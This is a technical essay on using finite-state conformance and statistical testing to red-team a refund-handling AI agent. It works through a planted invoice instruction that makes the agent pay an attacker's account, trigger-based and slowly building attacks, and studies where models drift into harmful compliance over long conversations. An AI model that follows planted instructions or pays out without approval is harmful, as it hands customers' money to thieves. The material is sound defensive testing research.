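| 3 | 6,220 | 4,536 | 29,808 |

One of the 21 conversations for k = 0 exposes the payout-account fault. In it, the customer gives valid details, requests a refund, receives approval, changes the payout account and requests the refund again. The last reply should be "proposed", but the faulty agent replies "paid". The 21 conversations catch all 72 single transfer faults, while the tour caught 47. They also catch every combination of wrong replies and wrong next states that adds no new state.

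The k = 0 case, which assumes the agent has at most four states, shows why. A refund request gets four different replies after the four sequences in C, so the agent has exactly four states, and the reply to a refund request always identifies which one it is in. The other tests take each remaining transition and then send a refund request to identify the resulting state. If every reply matches the expected one, the agent's table is the same as the designers'.

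*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) divides the general proof into two steps. The first shows that every state of the implementation can be reached by a sequence in C followed by at most k inputs. The shortest route from the known states to any other state passes only through extra states and never visits one twice, so it takes at most k inputs. The second step shows that once the tests can reach every state, one more input followed by W checks every transition. The middle part of a test therefore has up to k + 1 inputs.

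The smallest suite can miss a fault that adds a state. Suppose that reading an outside document after approval moves the agent to a fifth state, which is like A except that changing the payout account no longer cancels the refund. With k = 0, the only test that sends a document after approval follows it with a refund request, and the agent correctly pays. With k = 1, another test puts an account change between the document and the refund request, and the agent wrongly pays the new account.

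Bonifacio and Moura (2015), in *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites*, calculate a number of states at which a given suite is certain to be incomplete. They find the shortest test that inserting inputs cannot turn into another test in the suite, add one to its length, and multiply by the number of states in the specification. For the 21 conversations, this gives (5 + 1) × 4 = 24 states. Their faulty machine contains six copies of the specification. It moves to the next copy whenever it receives the next input of the chosen test in the right state, and produces a wrong output only in the last copy. The document example shows that the guarantee can fail with only five states.

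### Making the state easier to see

The refund agent's suite is small partly because a single refund request identifies the state. According to Lee and Yannakakis, a machine with n states may need up to n − 1 separating sequences, each up to n − 1 inputs long. If the agent gave the same vague reply in V and P, a refund request would no longer distinguish them. The tester would have to repeat each test with a supervisor's approval at the end, which would double the first suite to 56 sequences.

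Some systems can report their state directly, through what Lee and Yannakakis call a status message. If the report is always accurate and doesn't change the state, a tour with a status check after every step is complete for k = 0. A tester of the refund agent could read the harness's verification and approval flags after each step of the 32-step tour, and would find the payout fault at step 31.

Reading the flags from the program is better than asking the agent in the chat, because a question adds text to the context. But the flags record only the declared state. They would be the same in A and in the fifth state that the document created, so checking them wouldn't reveal that fault.

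### Limiting distance instead of the number of states

The number of extra states to allow for, k, is hard to choose. Vaandrager and Melse object that a tester who can't see inside a system usually has no sensible way to limit k to a small number, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. One forgotten flag could give the refund agent eight states instead of four, which would require k = 4 and 37,324 sequences. Two could give it 16 states, which would require k = 12 and about 63 billion sequences.

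Their alternative is to limit how far the extra states are from those reached by known scenarios. The tester chooses these scenarios, typically a state cover. The fault domain contains every machine whose states are all within k inputs of a state reached by a known scenario, however many states there are. Suppose each forgotten flag can be set with a single input, without changing the declared state. All 16 states are then at most two inputs away from a state reached by a known scenario, so the suite for k = 2, which has 1,036 sequences, is enough.

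Vaandrager and Melse call such a suite k-A-complete, where A stands for the set of known scenarios, not the refund agent's approved state. The full definition also includes machines of any size in which two known scenarios lead to equivalent states. The suite catches these machines easily because it checks that the scenarios lead to states with different responses. With this addition, the new domain contains every machine in the old one.

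The new domain also includes much larger machines. For the refund agent, k = 1, 2 and 3 now allow up to 25, 151 and 907 states, compared with 5, 6 and 7 before. For a model of a FreeBSD internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 allows up to 9,309 states. At these sizes, the domain includes only machines whose extra states are close to known scenarios.

The W-method needs no extra tests to give the stronger guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse proved that its existing tests catch more faults than its inventors had shown. The same holds for Wp and HSI, which can use fewer tests by choosing separating sequences to suit the state a test should have reached. For the refund agent, all three methods produce the same suite, since a refund request separates every pair of states.

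Three other well-known methods, H, SPY and SPYH, need fewer tests but don't always give the stronger guarantee. For example, for a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked, SPYH produces five tests that catch every faulty turnstile with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse found a faulty turnstile with five states, all within one input of a known scenario, that passes all five tests. It differs from the specification when someone inserts a coin, pushes, inserts another coin and pushes again.

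To prove their result, they arrange the tests in a tree. Each node is an input sequence that the tests have tried, and two nodes are "apart" if some continuation got different replies from them. Nodes that are apart must correspond to different states of the implementation. Inner nodes are at most k inputs beyond a known scenario, and outer nodes are exactly k + 1 inputs beyond one. The suite is complete if the tree meets these conditions:

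- The known scenarios cover every declared state once and are all apart from one another.
- The tests have tried every input at every inner node.
- Each outer node is apart from all the known scenarios except one, so it can match only one declared state.
- Each outer node is apart from every inner node that doesn't match the same declared state.

Suppose the specification and the implementation run side by side on an endless input sequence. While the run stays on inner nodes, the tests have already shown that the next outputs agree. When it reaches an outer node, the implementation is in a state that, by assumption, lies within k inputs of a known scenario, so some inner node leads to the same implementation state. The two nodes can't be apart, because one state can't produce two different outputs for the same inputs. By the last condition, they therefore match the same declared state, so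 the comparison can continue from the inner node and the outputs never differ.

The last condition is also where the H-method falls short, because it compares only nodes that lie on the same path through the tree.

This theorem covers only machines in the fault domain and does not establish how many real faults fall within it. Vaandrager and Melse call this an important question for future work. They point to experiments by Hübner, Huang and Peleska, who planted faults in software for an airbag controller and a speed monitor like those used on trains. Suites from the W and Wp methods found significantly more faults than ordinary random testing, even when the faulty system was outside the domain the suites were built for.

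### The premises applied to an agent

These methods were developed for circuits and communication protocols, and none of the papers above applies them to a language-model agent. The guarantees carry over only if several premises hold, most of which are hard for agents to meet.

The W-method tries every input, so it only works when the number of inputs is finite. In *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2026) show how to relax this requirement when a system sorts its inputs by known conditions. In one example, the input can be any whole number, and the system uses six conditions, such as whether the number is even, and five output formulas. Four test values, −11, −2, 7 and 14, are enough to represent all whole numbers. The method requires a finite list of every condition and output formula the system might use, a limit on its number of states, and a reliable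 reset.

Parts of a harness fit this description. If the code's only rule about amounts is that refunds above £100 need approval, a tester can read that rule and let one request for £50 and one for £500 represent all the others. But there is no comparable list of the conditions under which a language model treats one invoice differently from another, and "outside document" in the refund table covers an unlimited number of possible texts.

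Each test also needs a reliable reset, which for an agent means restoring the context, persistent memory, harness variables and outside environment. If memory survives between tests, an unexpected reply may come from any earlier conversation. Lee and Yannakakis describe methods that replace the resets with one long input sequence, but these suit agents badly because the context keeps growing, so the agent may never return to quite the same state.

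Lee and Yannakakis also assume that the implementation doesn't change during the test. At ten seconds per reply, the suite for k = 3 would take about 83 hours if the tester ran one conversation at a time. A provider could update the model in that time, and the results would then come from two different agents.

Determinism matters because the method infers the agent's state from a single reply. If the payout fault appeared in only one conversation in ten, the test for it would still pass nine times out of ten. Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata, but a language model's varying replies raise further problems.

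Even a perfect conformance test can only show that the agent matches its specification. The refund table lets a verified customer change the payout account before requesting a refund. Someone who takes over the conversation after verification can enter a new account, request a refund, wait for a supervisor to approve it and collect the money. Every reply matches the table, so the agent would pass every suite in this section. Many agents also lack a suitable specification. A graph of agents, tools and handovers, like the one Kahani and Bagherzadeh extract, doesn't give the next state for each input, so the W-method can't derive tests from it.

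### Slow attacks and hidden triggers

The remaining premise is that faults lie close to known scenarios. In the earlier example, an invoice contains a planted instruction that takes effect only if the payout account changes after approval. Suppose the tester uses this invoice as the outside document, the instruction works only if the agent reads it in state V, and its effect survives a failed identity check. The agent then has eight states, the original four and a compromised version of each.

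A tester who counts states needs k = 4 and 37,324 sequences. Measuring distance instead gives k = 3, because the farthest compromised state, the approved one, is three inputs (the invoice, a refund request and an approval) from a known scenario. The suite for k = 3 has 6,220 sequences and is guaranteed to catch the fault, which it does with a test of only six inputs.

Some ways of shrinking the suite would remove this test. Kruger and colleagues leave out inputs that seem irrelevant to reaching new states. For a toy coffee machine, dropping two of the four inputs from the middle part of the tests reduces a suite from 112 tests to 12. One of their rules drops inputs that never change the state in the specification, except in the last two positions of the middle part. The outside document is such an input in the refund table, so the smaller suite would miss the invoice attack. Kruger and colleagues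 acknowledge that this can miss faults and combine several reduced suites to limit the risk, but their rule is a poor fit for red teaming because an attacker may control an input that should have no effect.

Attacks that build up gradually are much farther from the known scenarios. The longest test in the k = 3 suite for the refund agent has only eight inputs, whereas Sun and colleagues saw agents' behaviour change over twenty ordinary tasks. *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing from a Finite State Machine* notes that resets split testing into shorter sequences, which may reduce the chance of finding faults that involve extra states.

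Reaching such faults by raising k takes a very large number of test sequences. Suppose the refund agent's behaviour depends on its declared state and on how many documents it has read, up to twenty. It could then have 84 states, some of them twenty inputs away from a known scenario. The W-method would need k = 20 and about 10^17 sequences.

Adding known scenarios requires far fewer sequences. The tester could list 84 scenarios, one for each declared state after each number of documents from zero to twenty. Every state is then reached at the end of a known scenario, so k = 0 is enough and the suite has 84 × 7 = 588 sequences. The guarantee still holds, because the second step in the proof by Kruger and colleagues requires only that the listed sequences reach every state. The reduction depends entirely on knowing that the number of documents matters. If the agent's behaviour depended on their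 order or content instead, the 588 sequences might miss the fault.

The distance can be misleadingly small for an attack that waits for a trigger. An agent that misbehaves after reading a particular phrase is only one input from a known scenario, but the tester has to include that phrase among the inputs. Increasing k produces longer sequences of the same six inputs without adding new ones. Splitting outside documents into ten kinds would give the refund agent 15 inputs and raise the suite for k = 3 from 6,220 sequences to 216,964, but the suite would still find the trigger only if one of the ten sample documents contained it.

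A trigger can also depend on something the table doesn't treat as an input, such as the date. The tester can control the clock during the tests and add "the date changes" as a seventh input, which raises the k = 3 suite to 11,204 sequences. If the fault appears only on one day, the tests catch it only if the clock reaches that day.

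## Conformance testing when outputs vary between runs

The W-method identifies the refund agent's state from a single reply, so the agent must always respond the same way to the same history. Language models often don't. In the 1990s, Jan Tretmans developed a standard of correctness that tolerates variation, called input-output conformance, or ioco. A system conforms if, after every trace the specification allows, it produces only outputs the specification permits at that point, where silence counts as an output.

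### Permitted outputs and silence

Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Quiescence*, define the relation between an implementation I and a specification S as follows:

I ioco S if and only if out(I after σ) ⊆ out(S after σ) for every σ in Straces(S)

Straces(S) is the set of the specification's traces, including any silences in them. "I after σ" is the set of states the implementation could be in after the trace σ, and "out" gives every output possible in those states. The symbol ⊆ means everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

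A system is quiescent when it will produce no output until it receives another input. Stokkink, Timmer and Stoelinga (2012), in *Talking quiescence*, give the example of a cash machine, which should be quiescent just after paying out, because any further output would be a second payment, but is faulty if it stays silent when a payment is due. If silence didn't count as an output, a system that never replied would conform to every specification, because its set of outputs would always be empty.

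Suppose the designers of the refund agent relax two cells of their table. When a verified customer requests a refund, the agent may either propose it and move to P or ask for an order number and stay in V. When a customer changes the payout account after approval, the agent may either accept the change, cancel the refund and return to V, or refuse the change and stay in A. After each reply it has to wait silently. Two agents might then behave like this:

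| Situation | Permitted outputs | Cautious agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verified customer requests a refund | proposed, order number requested | proposed | proposed |
| The customer changes the account after approval | change accepted, change refused | change refused | change accepted |
| The customer requests a refund after that change was accepted | proposed, order number requested | never occurs | paid |
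| The agent has just paid an approved refund | silence | silence | silence |

The cautious agent conforms, even though it never asks for an order number and never accepts a change after approval. It can't produce the trace in the third row, so it has no outputs there that could break a rule. The faulty agent doesn't conform, because its payout fault means it can output "paid" in that row, which isn't permitted. A test of exact equivalence with the original table would reject both agents, because the table requires the agent to accept the change.

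A tester can't wait forever to confirm that an agent is silent, so testers set a time limit. Brandán Briones and colleagues prove that, in a model where every output arrives before the limit, this gives the same tests and verdicts as the theory without clocks. Agents can break that condition, since a slow tool call may outlast the limit and a refund scheduled for midnight may arrive hours after the agent has gone quiet. Stokkink and colleagues rule out any output that follows an observed silence without a new input, so to allow the delayed refund, the tester would have to treat the passing of time as an input.

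The theory also requires the implementation to be input-enabled, meaning it accepts every input in every state. Chat agents roughly satisfy this because the harness can usually add another message to the context. If the harness blocks messages while a tool is running, the tester can treat the block as an output, such as "busy".

### What a partial specification leaves open

Exact equivalence forces designers to choose one correct response to every input, even when several would be fine. With ioco, they can permit many outputs and forbid only the dangerous ones. For example, a red team could allow the refund agent to output anything at any time, except that it may pay only if a supervisor has approved the refund since the last payment or account change. This specification ignores wording and helpfulness, so the team can start testing without defining a good reply. *A conformance relation and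 complete test suites for I/O systems* (Bonifacio and Moura, 2019) generalises ioco so that testers can list undesired behaviours directly.

The relation covers only traces that appear in the specification. *A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage* (Brinksma, Stoelinga and Brandán Briones, 2006) points out that if the specification omits an input in some state, the implementation may do anything after receiving it there. For example, if the designers omit outside documents because documents should have no effect, an agent that pays a refund whenever an invoice contains an instruction to do so would still conform. A red team's specification therefore has to include every input an attacker might control, even if it permits many outputs afterwards.

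### Complete suites with looser comparisons

Allowing several outputs makes complete test suites harder to build. According to *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco* (2014), existing methods needed an unbounded number of executions to deliver a complete suite. The paper constructs a finite complete suite for a chosen fault domain, under certain assumptions about the specification and the implementation. But Bonifacio and Moura prove that, in the worst case, the size of a complete suite for implementations with up to m states grows at least as fast as 1.61^m, whereas the W-method's suites grow exponentially only with the number of extra states.

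Testers of free-text replies usually have to accept outputs that are merely similar to the expected ones. *Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) shows that the W, Wp and HSI methods can then miss faults within their own fault domain. Its example is a thermostat whose temperature reading may be wrong by up to half a degree. The expected readings differ between the specification's two states, heater on and heater off, but a reading of 19.5 degrees is close enough to both. A suite that uses the reading to identify states misses a thermostat that gives "off" instead of "on" at the third use of the switch.

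The usual proofs rely on the fact that if two states give different responses, any third state must differ from at least one of them. This doesn't hold for similarity, because a third response can be similar to two responses that aren't similar to each other. Hierons and Mousavi therefore require sequences that strongly separate the states, meaning that no possible response is acceptable for both. The three methods are complete again with such sequences. For the thermostat, the tester can use the switch instead of the reading.

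The same thing could happen to the refund agent. Suppose the expected reply to a refund request is "I have opened a new refund request" in V and "Your earlier request is still waiting" in P, but the agent says "Your request is with a supervisor" in both states, and a judge accepts this as close enough to either. Suppose also that changing the payout account fails to cancel a waiting refund, so the agent stays in P. The smallest W-method suite checks this transition by sending another refund request, and the judge accepts the reply. An attacker could change the account while the supervisor is considering the original refund and receive the money after approval. A test that ends with a supervisor's approval would find the fault if the tester compares exact entries in the tool log, because the log should show nothing to approve.

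This repair deals only with loose comparison. The proof covers deterministic machines that specify what happens for every input in every state, and Hierons and Mousavi leave nondeterministic machines to future work.

### When the agent chooses the route

For a deterministic agent, a test can be a fixed list of inputs. If the agent may reply in several ways, the tester has to see each reply before choosing the next input, so a test becomes a tree of possible conversations. In the relaxed refund specification, for example, the agent may respond to a refund request by asking for an order number. If the tester sends the supervisor's approval anyway, the agent will reply that there is nothing to approve, and the rest of the test will take place in state V instead of state A.

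Even a test that adapts to the agent's replies can't force it down a particular branch, which testers call a lack of controllability. Suppose the agent accepts an account change after approval in 20% of runs. In the other 80% it refuses, so the test never reaches the situation where the payout fault could appear. The cautious agent, which always refuses, never reaches it, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether acceptance is impossible or just rare.

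*Interpreting a Successful Testing Process* (Stoelinga and Timmer, 2009) distinguishes the coverage a test suite could achieve from the coverage it achieves in a given execution. In the paper's example, a vending machine may serve either tea or coffee for 20 cents. Running the same test twice could check the machine's behavior after coffee twice, but if one run produces tea, the suite checks that behavior only once. A red team should likewise measure coverage from execution traces, not from the test plan.

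Testers can also bypass the routing by restoring a saved context, memory and set of harness variables in which a refund is already approved. This makes the state easy to reach, but every run then starts from the same history. If the team wrote that history itself, it may be one the agent would never have produced.

### How many runs each test needs

If a fault appears in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, 59 runs reduce that chance to just under 5%, so they detect the fault with 95% probability. The smallest W-method suite for the refund agent has 28 sequences, which become 1,652 runs. Dropping the redundant sequences leaves 21 conversations and 1,239 runs. Rarer faults need many more:

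| Fault appears in | Runs per sequence | Runs for 28 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 59 | 1,652 |
| 1% of runs | 299 | 8,372 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 83,860 |

Rare failures matter because attackers can try again. An attack with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Poor controllability increases the number of test runs needed. If only 20% of runs reach the relevant situation and the fault appears in 5% of those, a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, compared with 59 if every run reached the situation.

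The 95% also applies to only one fault. If each of the 21 conversations could expose a different fault that appears in 5% of runs, 59 runs per conversation would leave a 65% chance of missing at least one fault. A 95% chance of finding them all requires 118 runs per conversation.

Stoelinga and Timmer use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that a fault remains after n clean runs. If e is the probability, before testing, that the fault exists, the probability afterwards is:

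e(1 − p)^n / (e(1 − p)^n + 1 − e)

Suppose the tester thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent has a fault that would appear in 5% of runs. After 59 clean runs, the chance that the fault exists falls to about 1.2%. Only runs that reached the relevant point count towards the 59. The model treats errors in different places as independent, which is questionable for agents, because a single planted instruction could make an agent break its rules in every state.

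### From permitted outputs to permitted rates

The ioco relation does not account for failure rates, so the refund agent does not conform if it could ever pay without approval, however rarely. A language model usually samples each word from a distribution that gives even very unlikely words some probability, so a forbidden tool call is seldom impossible unless the harness blocks it. This makes ioco a sensible standard for restrictions that the harness enforces. For behaviour that depends on the model, a tester needs to decide what failure rate is tolerable.

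In the 2010s, Marcus Gerhold and Mariëlle Stoelinga extended ioco to specifications that give a probability for each output. To conform, an implementation must produce only permitted outputs, and their frequencies must fit the specification. Testers check the frequencies by repeating the same input sequence and using a statistical test to see whether the results are consistent with the expected distribution, as Hierons and Mousavi describe.

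For example, the shop might want the harness to pick one refund in ten at random for a manual check. An agent that never picks any would still produce only permitted outputs, so it would pass ordinary ioco. But a correct agent has only about a 0.2% chance of picking none in 60 refunds, so a statistical test would probably reject the faulty one. Few agent behaviours have a target frequency like this. Red teams more often need an upper limit on how often something bad happens.

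### Pass, fail or inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a framework for checking whether an agent has got worse after an update. The tester sets a minimum pass rate, runs a scenario repeatedly and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. The lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just over 85%, so the agent passes.

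The third verdict is useful for red teaming, where a few clean runs can look like evidence of safety. An agent that has to be safe in at least 95% of runs needs 73 clean runs to pass, and one that has to be safe in at least 99.9% needs 3,838. For serious harms, though, the tester may not want a "pass" that tolerates any failures, since one confirmed payment to a thief shows that the attack can work.

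Bhardwaj also uses a sequential test, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, which updates the evidence after every run and stops when it is strong enough. The tester chooses an acceptable pass rate and an unacceptable one. Each result then adds to a running total the logarithm of its probability under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one. A low total means a pass and a high total means a fail. With rates of 90% and 80%, a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good agent and a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad one, the test takes about 54 runs on average at either rate. A test of fixed size would need roughly 100. (The paper gives averages of 52 and 34, but the second figure doesn't follow from its formula.)

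A red team would set the rates much closer to 100%. If a safe-run rate of 99.9% is acceptable and 99% is not, the same test passes an agent after 249 clean runs and fails it after two early violations.

AgentAssay's experiments covered five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 runs at a total cost of $227. The sequential test used 22 runs, 78% fewer than the fixed test's 100. The agents passed every run in this comparison, so the sequential test necessarily stopped after exactly 22 runs each time. The result shows how quickly the method approves an agent that never fails, but not how well it detects one that sometimes fails.

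Another part of the framework compares "fingerprints" of the traces, such as the number of steps and the amount of text. It detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, but such changes may be unrelated to safety. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation, and Bhardwaj did not test agents under attack.

The verdicts also depend on the runs being independent. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store and reuse responses to identical inputs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. Model updates and leftover memory can also distort the results, as they can with the W-method.

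### Weighting faults by severity

Transition coverage counts testing a payment the same as testing a document summary. Brinksma and colleagues instead weight every possible error trace by its severity and give correct traces a weight of zero. A suite's coverage is the total weight of the error traces it could detect, divided by the total weight of all error traces. Each error trace counts once, even if several tests include it.

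Weighted coverage depends on the agent's specified behaviour, not on how the designers draw the table. If they split V into two states that behave identically, the refund agent goes from 24 transitions to 30, and a suite's transition coverage may change even though the specified behaviour does not. The weighted coverage stays the same.

There are infinitely many error traces, so the weights have to shrink or stop somewhere for the total to be finite. Brinksma and colleagues suggest either ignoring all errors beyond a certain number of steps or multiplying an error's weight by a discount factor for each step that comes before it. In the simplest version, the factor has to be less than 1/n, where n is the largest number of possible next steps.

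Discounting is poorly suited to red teaming. Suppose an unauthorised payment has a weight of 100 and a wrong message has a weight of 1. Counting a message and its reply as one step, the refund agent has six possible next steps, so the discount factor might be 0.15. The payout fault appears at the fifth step, which reduces its weight to 100 × 0.15^4, or about 0.05. A wrong message in the agent's first reply would count about 20 times as much as the payout fault. Brinksma and colleagues justify discounting by arguing that errors in the near future are worse than those in the far future, but an attacker can make a conversation as long as the attack requires.

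Each transition can also have its own factor, as long as the factors leaving a state add up to less than one. A tester could use 0.9 for every step towards the payout fault and 0.01 for the alternatives, which would keep the theft's weight at about 66. This works only for attack routes that the tester already suspects.

The choice of discount factors can affect measured coverage more than the choice of tests. In an experiment on a chat protocol with 39 states, Brinksma and colleagues calculated the coverage of all tests of length four under three sets of discount factors and got 98%, 47% and 34%. They also prove that a tester can choose factors that push the coverage of all tests up to any given length as close to zero as desired. This lets testers demand long tests, but it makes a coverage percentage meaningless without the discount factors used to calculate it.

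A limit on length is easier to interpret. A red team could count every error within the first eight steps at full weight and report that it did not test longer sequences. The coverage percentage would usually be tiny, since the refund agent has 7,776 possible input sequences of length five alone, but the team could still use the weights to decide which tests to run first.

### Judges that miss violations

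All the run counts above assume that the oracle detects every violation. If a judge detects only 80% of them, a fault that appears in 5% of runs shows up in 4% of the verdicts. Each sequence then needs 74 runs instead of 59, and the 28 sequences need 2,072 in total. If the judge detects only half of the violations, each sequence needs 119 runs, and the total rises to 3,332.

These figures depend on the judge's misses being random. A judge that reads only the agent's final reply can miss the same forbidden tool call on every run. Repeating the test won't fix this and can make the tester more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an agent is safe in 92% of runs and the judge misses half the violations. The agent then appears safe in 96% of runs, and with enough runs it will almost certainly pass a 95% threshold.

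A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe runs would produce about 17 false alarms over 1,652 runs of a faultless agent. Testers can review those by hand, whereas a missed violation looks like any other clean run. In discussing judge error, Bhardwaj multiplies the chance that the agent is correct by the chance that the judge is correct. This leaves out runs in which the agent does something wrong and the judge approves it, which a red team most needs to know about.

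Bhardwaj recommends fixed rules over model-based judges where possible. For the refund agent, the tester can compare payments in the tool log with the approvals that came before them. Where a judge is unavoidable, the tester can try it on traces that contain known violations. If the judge catches 59 out of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those in the sample.

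## Whether an agent's context can be reduced to finitely many states

The refund agent's table sorts conversations into four states, but the running agent may not behave according to that sorting. Tests based on the table are only as good as the sorting. A tester needs a definition of "state" that doesn't depend on any particular table before asking whether a better table exists.

### States defined by future behaviour

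Two histories lead to the same state if no future inputs can tell them apart. The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode based a theory of finite automata on this idea in the late 1950s. For an agent that always responds the same way to the same history, the definition is:

h ≡ h′ if and only if out(h, w) = out(h′, w) for every input sequence w

Here h and h′ are histories, and out(h, w) is the sequence of outputs the agent gives when it receives the inputs w after h. The relation sorts histories into classes. By the version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem for machines with outputs, a finite-state machine can reproduce the agent's behaviour if and only if the number of classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state per class.

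In the refund table, a customer who has just passed the identity check and one who has just received a refund are both in V. Their histories differ, but the table gives the same replies to anything either does next. Grouping histories this way sorts infinitely many of them into four classes.

Other agents would need infinitely many states. Suppose the shop gives out store credit with no upper limit, and customers can spend it one pound at a time. Someone with £301 can make one more £1 purchase than someone with £300 before the agent refuses, so each balance needs its own state.

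For an agent whose replies vary, the definition compares probabilities:

h ≡ h′ if and only if P(z | h, w) = P(z | h′, w) for every input sequence w and output sequence z

A tester can show that two histories differ with a single separating sequence, but showing that they are equivalent requires ruling out every possible separating sequence, which again requires a limit on the number of states.

### Ten to the power of 5,000 contexts

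Agent testers can usually save, read, edit and restore the context, whereas classical testers had to infer the state of a sealed device. The context, harness variables, memory and outside environment together determine the probabilities of what the model writes next, so in one sense the context is already the state. However, testers cannot directly observe which differences in the text matter.

If every context counts as a separate state, a test suite can cover almost none of them. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 different tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible contexts of 1,000 tokens. Testing a trillion of them would cover only 10^−4,988 of the total. Most of these contexts are gibberish, but excluding those would still leave far too many to test. Even with only two sensible choices for each token, there would be about 10^301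 contexts.

Context windows have a maximum length, so the number of possible contexts is finite. An agent with limited memory and a limited environment therefore has finitely many states, but there may be too many to test.

Merging only contexts that lead to exactly the same behaviour won't make the number of states small, because moving a comma probably changes the model's output probabilities a little. Testers therefore have to ignore some differences. They can compare only outputs that bear on safety, such as payments, and disregard wording, but the agent's own words go back into its context and may influence a later payment. They can also accept small differences in probability, but these add up over a conversation. If two contexts lead to different behaviour in at most one run in 1,000 at each step, conversations of 50 steps can still differ in nearly 5% of runs.

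A tolerance also prevents a clean division of contexts into classes, because two contexts can each be close to a third but not to each other. Hierons and Mousavi found the same flaw in similarity between replies.

### The argument for testing abstract states

An abstraction is a function, here called α, that maps each context to one of a manageable number of abstract states. The argument for testing those instead of contexts has four steps:

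1. The agent's safety depends on only a few features of its history.
2. A tester can find those features and write an α that keeps them.
3. Contexts that α maps to the same abstract state behave alike.
4. A suite that covers every abstract state, and the transitions between them, has therefore tested the agent's behaviour in general.

In software testing, the uniformity hypothesis is the assumption that contexts in one group behave alike, so a program that passes on one passes on all of them. Gilles Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre gave it this name in 1991. Nearly all testing relies on some version of this assumption. For example, a tester who checks a refund of £50 but not £51 assumes that if the first works, the second does too.

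For ordinary code, reading the program can often justify the assumption. With a language model, the evidence has to come from experiments.

### How much of the history matters

Some experiments suggest that a short description of an agent's history could capture much of its effect on behavior. When Sun and colleagues put ordinary tasks before a harmful request, the smaller Llama model acted safely in 38.8% of cases after one task and 55.1% after five, close to its rate after twenty. For that model, a tester could probably treat five and twenty tasks as the same state. The smallest Qwen model's rate rose from 57.6% after five tasks to 72.5% after twenty, so the same grouping would fit it badly.

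The researchers also recorded the models' internal activations as they began to answer each harmful request. They reduced the activations to two dimensions and found that a straight line between the safe and unsafe outcomes classified more than 90% of cases correctly. Two numbers that predict safety this well would make a very compact state. But this accuracy is less impressive for models that are nearly always safe. The larger Gemma model acted safely about 88% of the time, averaged over the history lengths, so a classifier that always guessed "safe" would do almost as well.

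A single fact in the history can matter more than everything else. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, includes 60 pairs of conversations that differ in one earlier user message. In one pair, the user plans to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the vehicle's stated height is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies stay the same. Four models answered each version three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether they had gone along with the plan:

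| Model | Went along when the risk was present | Went along when the edit removed the risk |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

The models were right to change their answers. Editing one message moved the rate by 64 to 72 percentage points, which fits the claim that few features matter. But the feature that mattered in this pair was whether the vehicle was taller than the garage, and a tester would be unlikely to include that in a state table before seeing the conversation. Each of the other pairs depends on a different fact. Behaviour may therefore depend on few features in any one conversation but on an enormous number across all conversations.

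### Features that a tester might choose wrongly

Conversation length is an obvious candidate for a feature, since any log records it. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, longer histories made agents safer. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found the reverse when a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help. Models that refused at first became much more likely to comply. After 30 to 40 turns, many of the user's messages were harmless again, yet the models' safety kept falling. A tester could not have predicted the models' behavior from either the conversation's length or the latest message.

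Sun and colleagues' own controls show how much the length leaves out. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama model twenty earlier tasks in each case but altered what the history contained:

| History before the harmful request | Safe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Real requests, real replies | 62% |
| Real requests, each answered with a short agreeable phrase | 86% |
| Random text as requests, real replies | 26% |

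An abstraction that recorded only "twenty earlier tasks" would merge all three into one state. The researchers conclude that the requests matter most. This is a problem for anyone testing a deployed agent, because users and attackers write the requests.

A feature can also be relevant but too coarse. Each of the 100 scenarios in *History Anchors* gives a model three past actions and asks it to choose the next one from two safe and two unsafe options. Under a neutral instruction, GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe action, even when all three past actions were unsafe. When an added sentence told it to stay consistent with the strategy in its history, it chose an unsafe action in at most 3% of scenarios after one unsafe action, 76% after two and 96% after three.

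If a tester records only whether the history contains any unsafe action, the histories behind GPT-5.5's 3% and 76% rates of unsafe choices fall into the same abstract state. Counting the unsafe actions would separate them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the count isn't needed to separate the low rate from the high one, because the rate rose from 4% to 100% at the first unsafe action. The effect of the sentence also depends on the history. With the sentence but an entirely safe history, 16 of the 17 models chose unsafely at most 7% of the time. A suite that varied the sentence and the history separately would have missed the problem in the strongest models.

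These tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off, and the unsafe actions always came last, so they don't show whether an older unsafe action matters as much as a recent one. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that the order of events can matter. It kept an attacker's final request fixed and shuffled the earlier parts of the conversation, and the models complied much less often, although the content was the same. Cutting the history short also reduced compliance. Inserting a refusal had the strongest effect when it came late or replaced the opening. A list of the topics that had come up would not distinguish the histories that led the models to comply from those that didn't.

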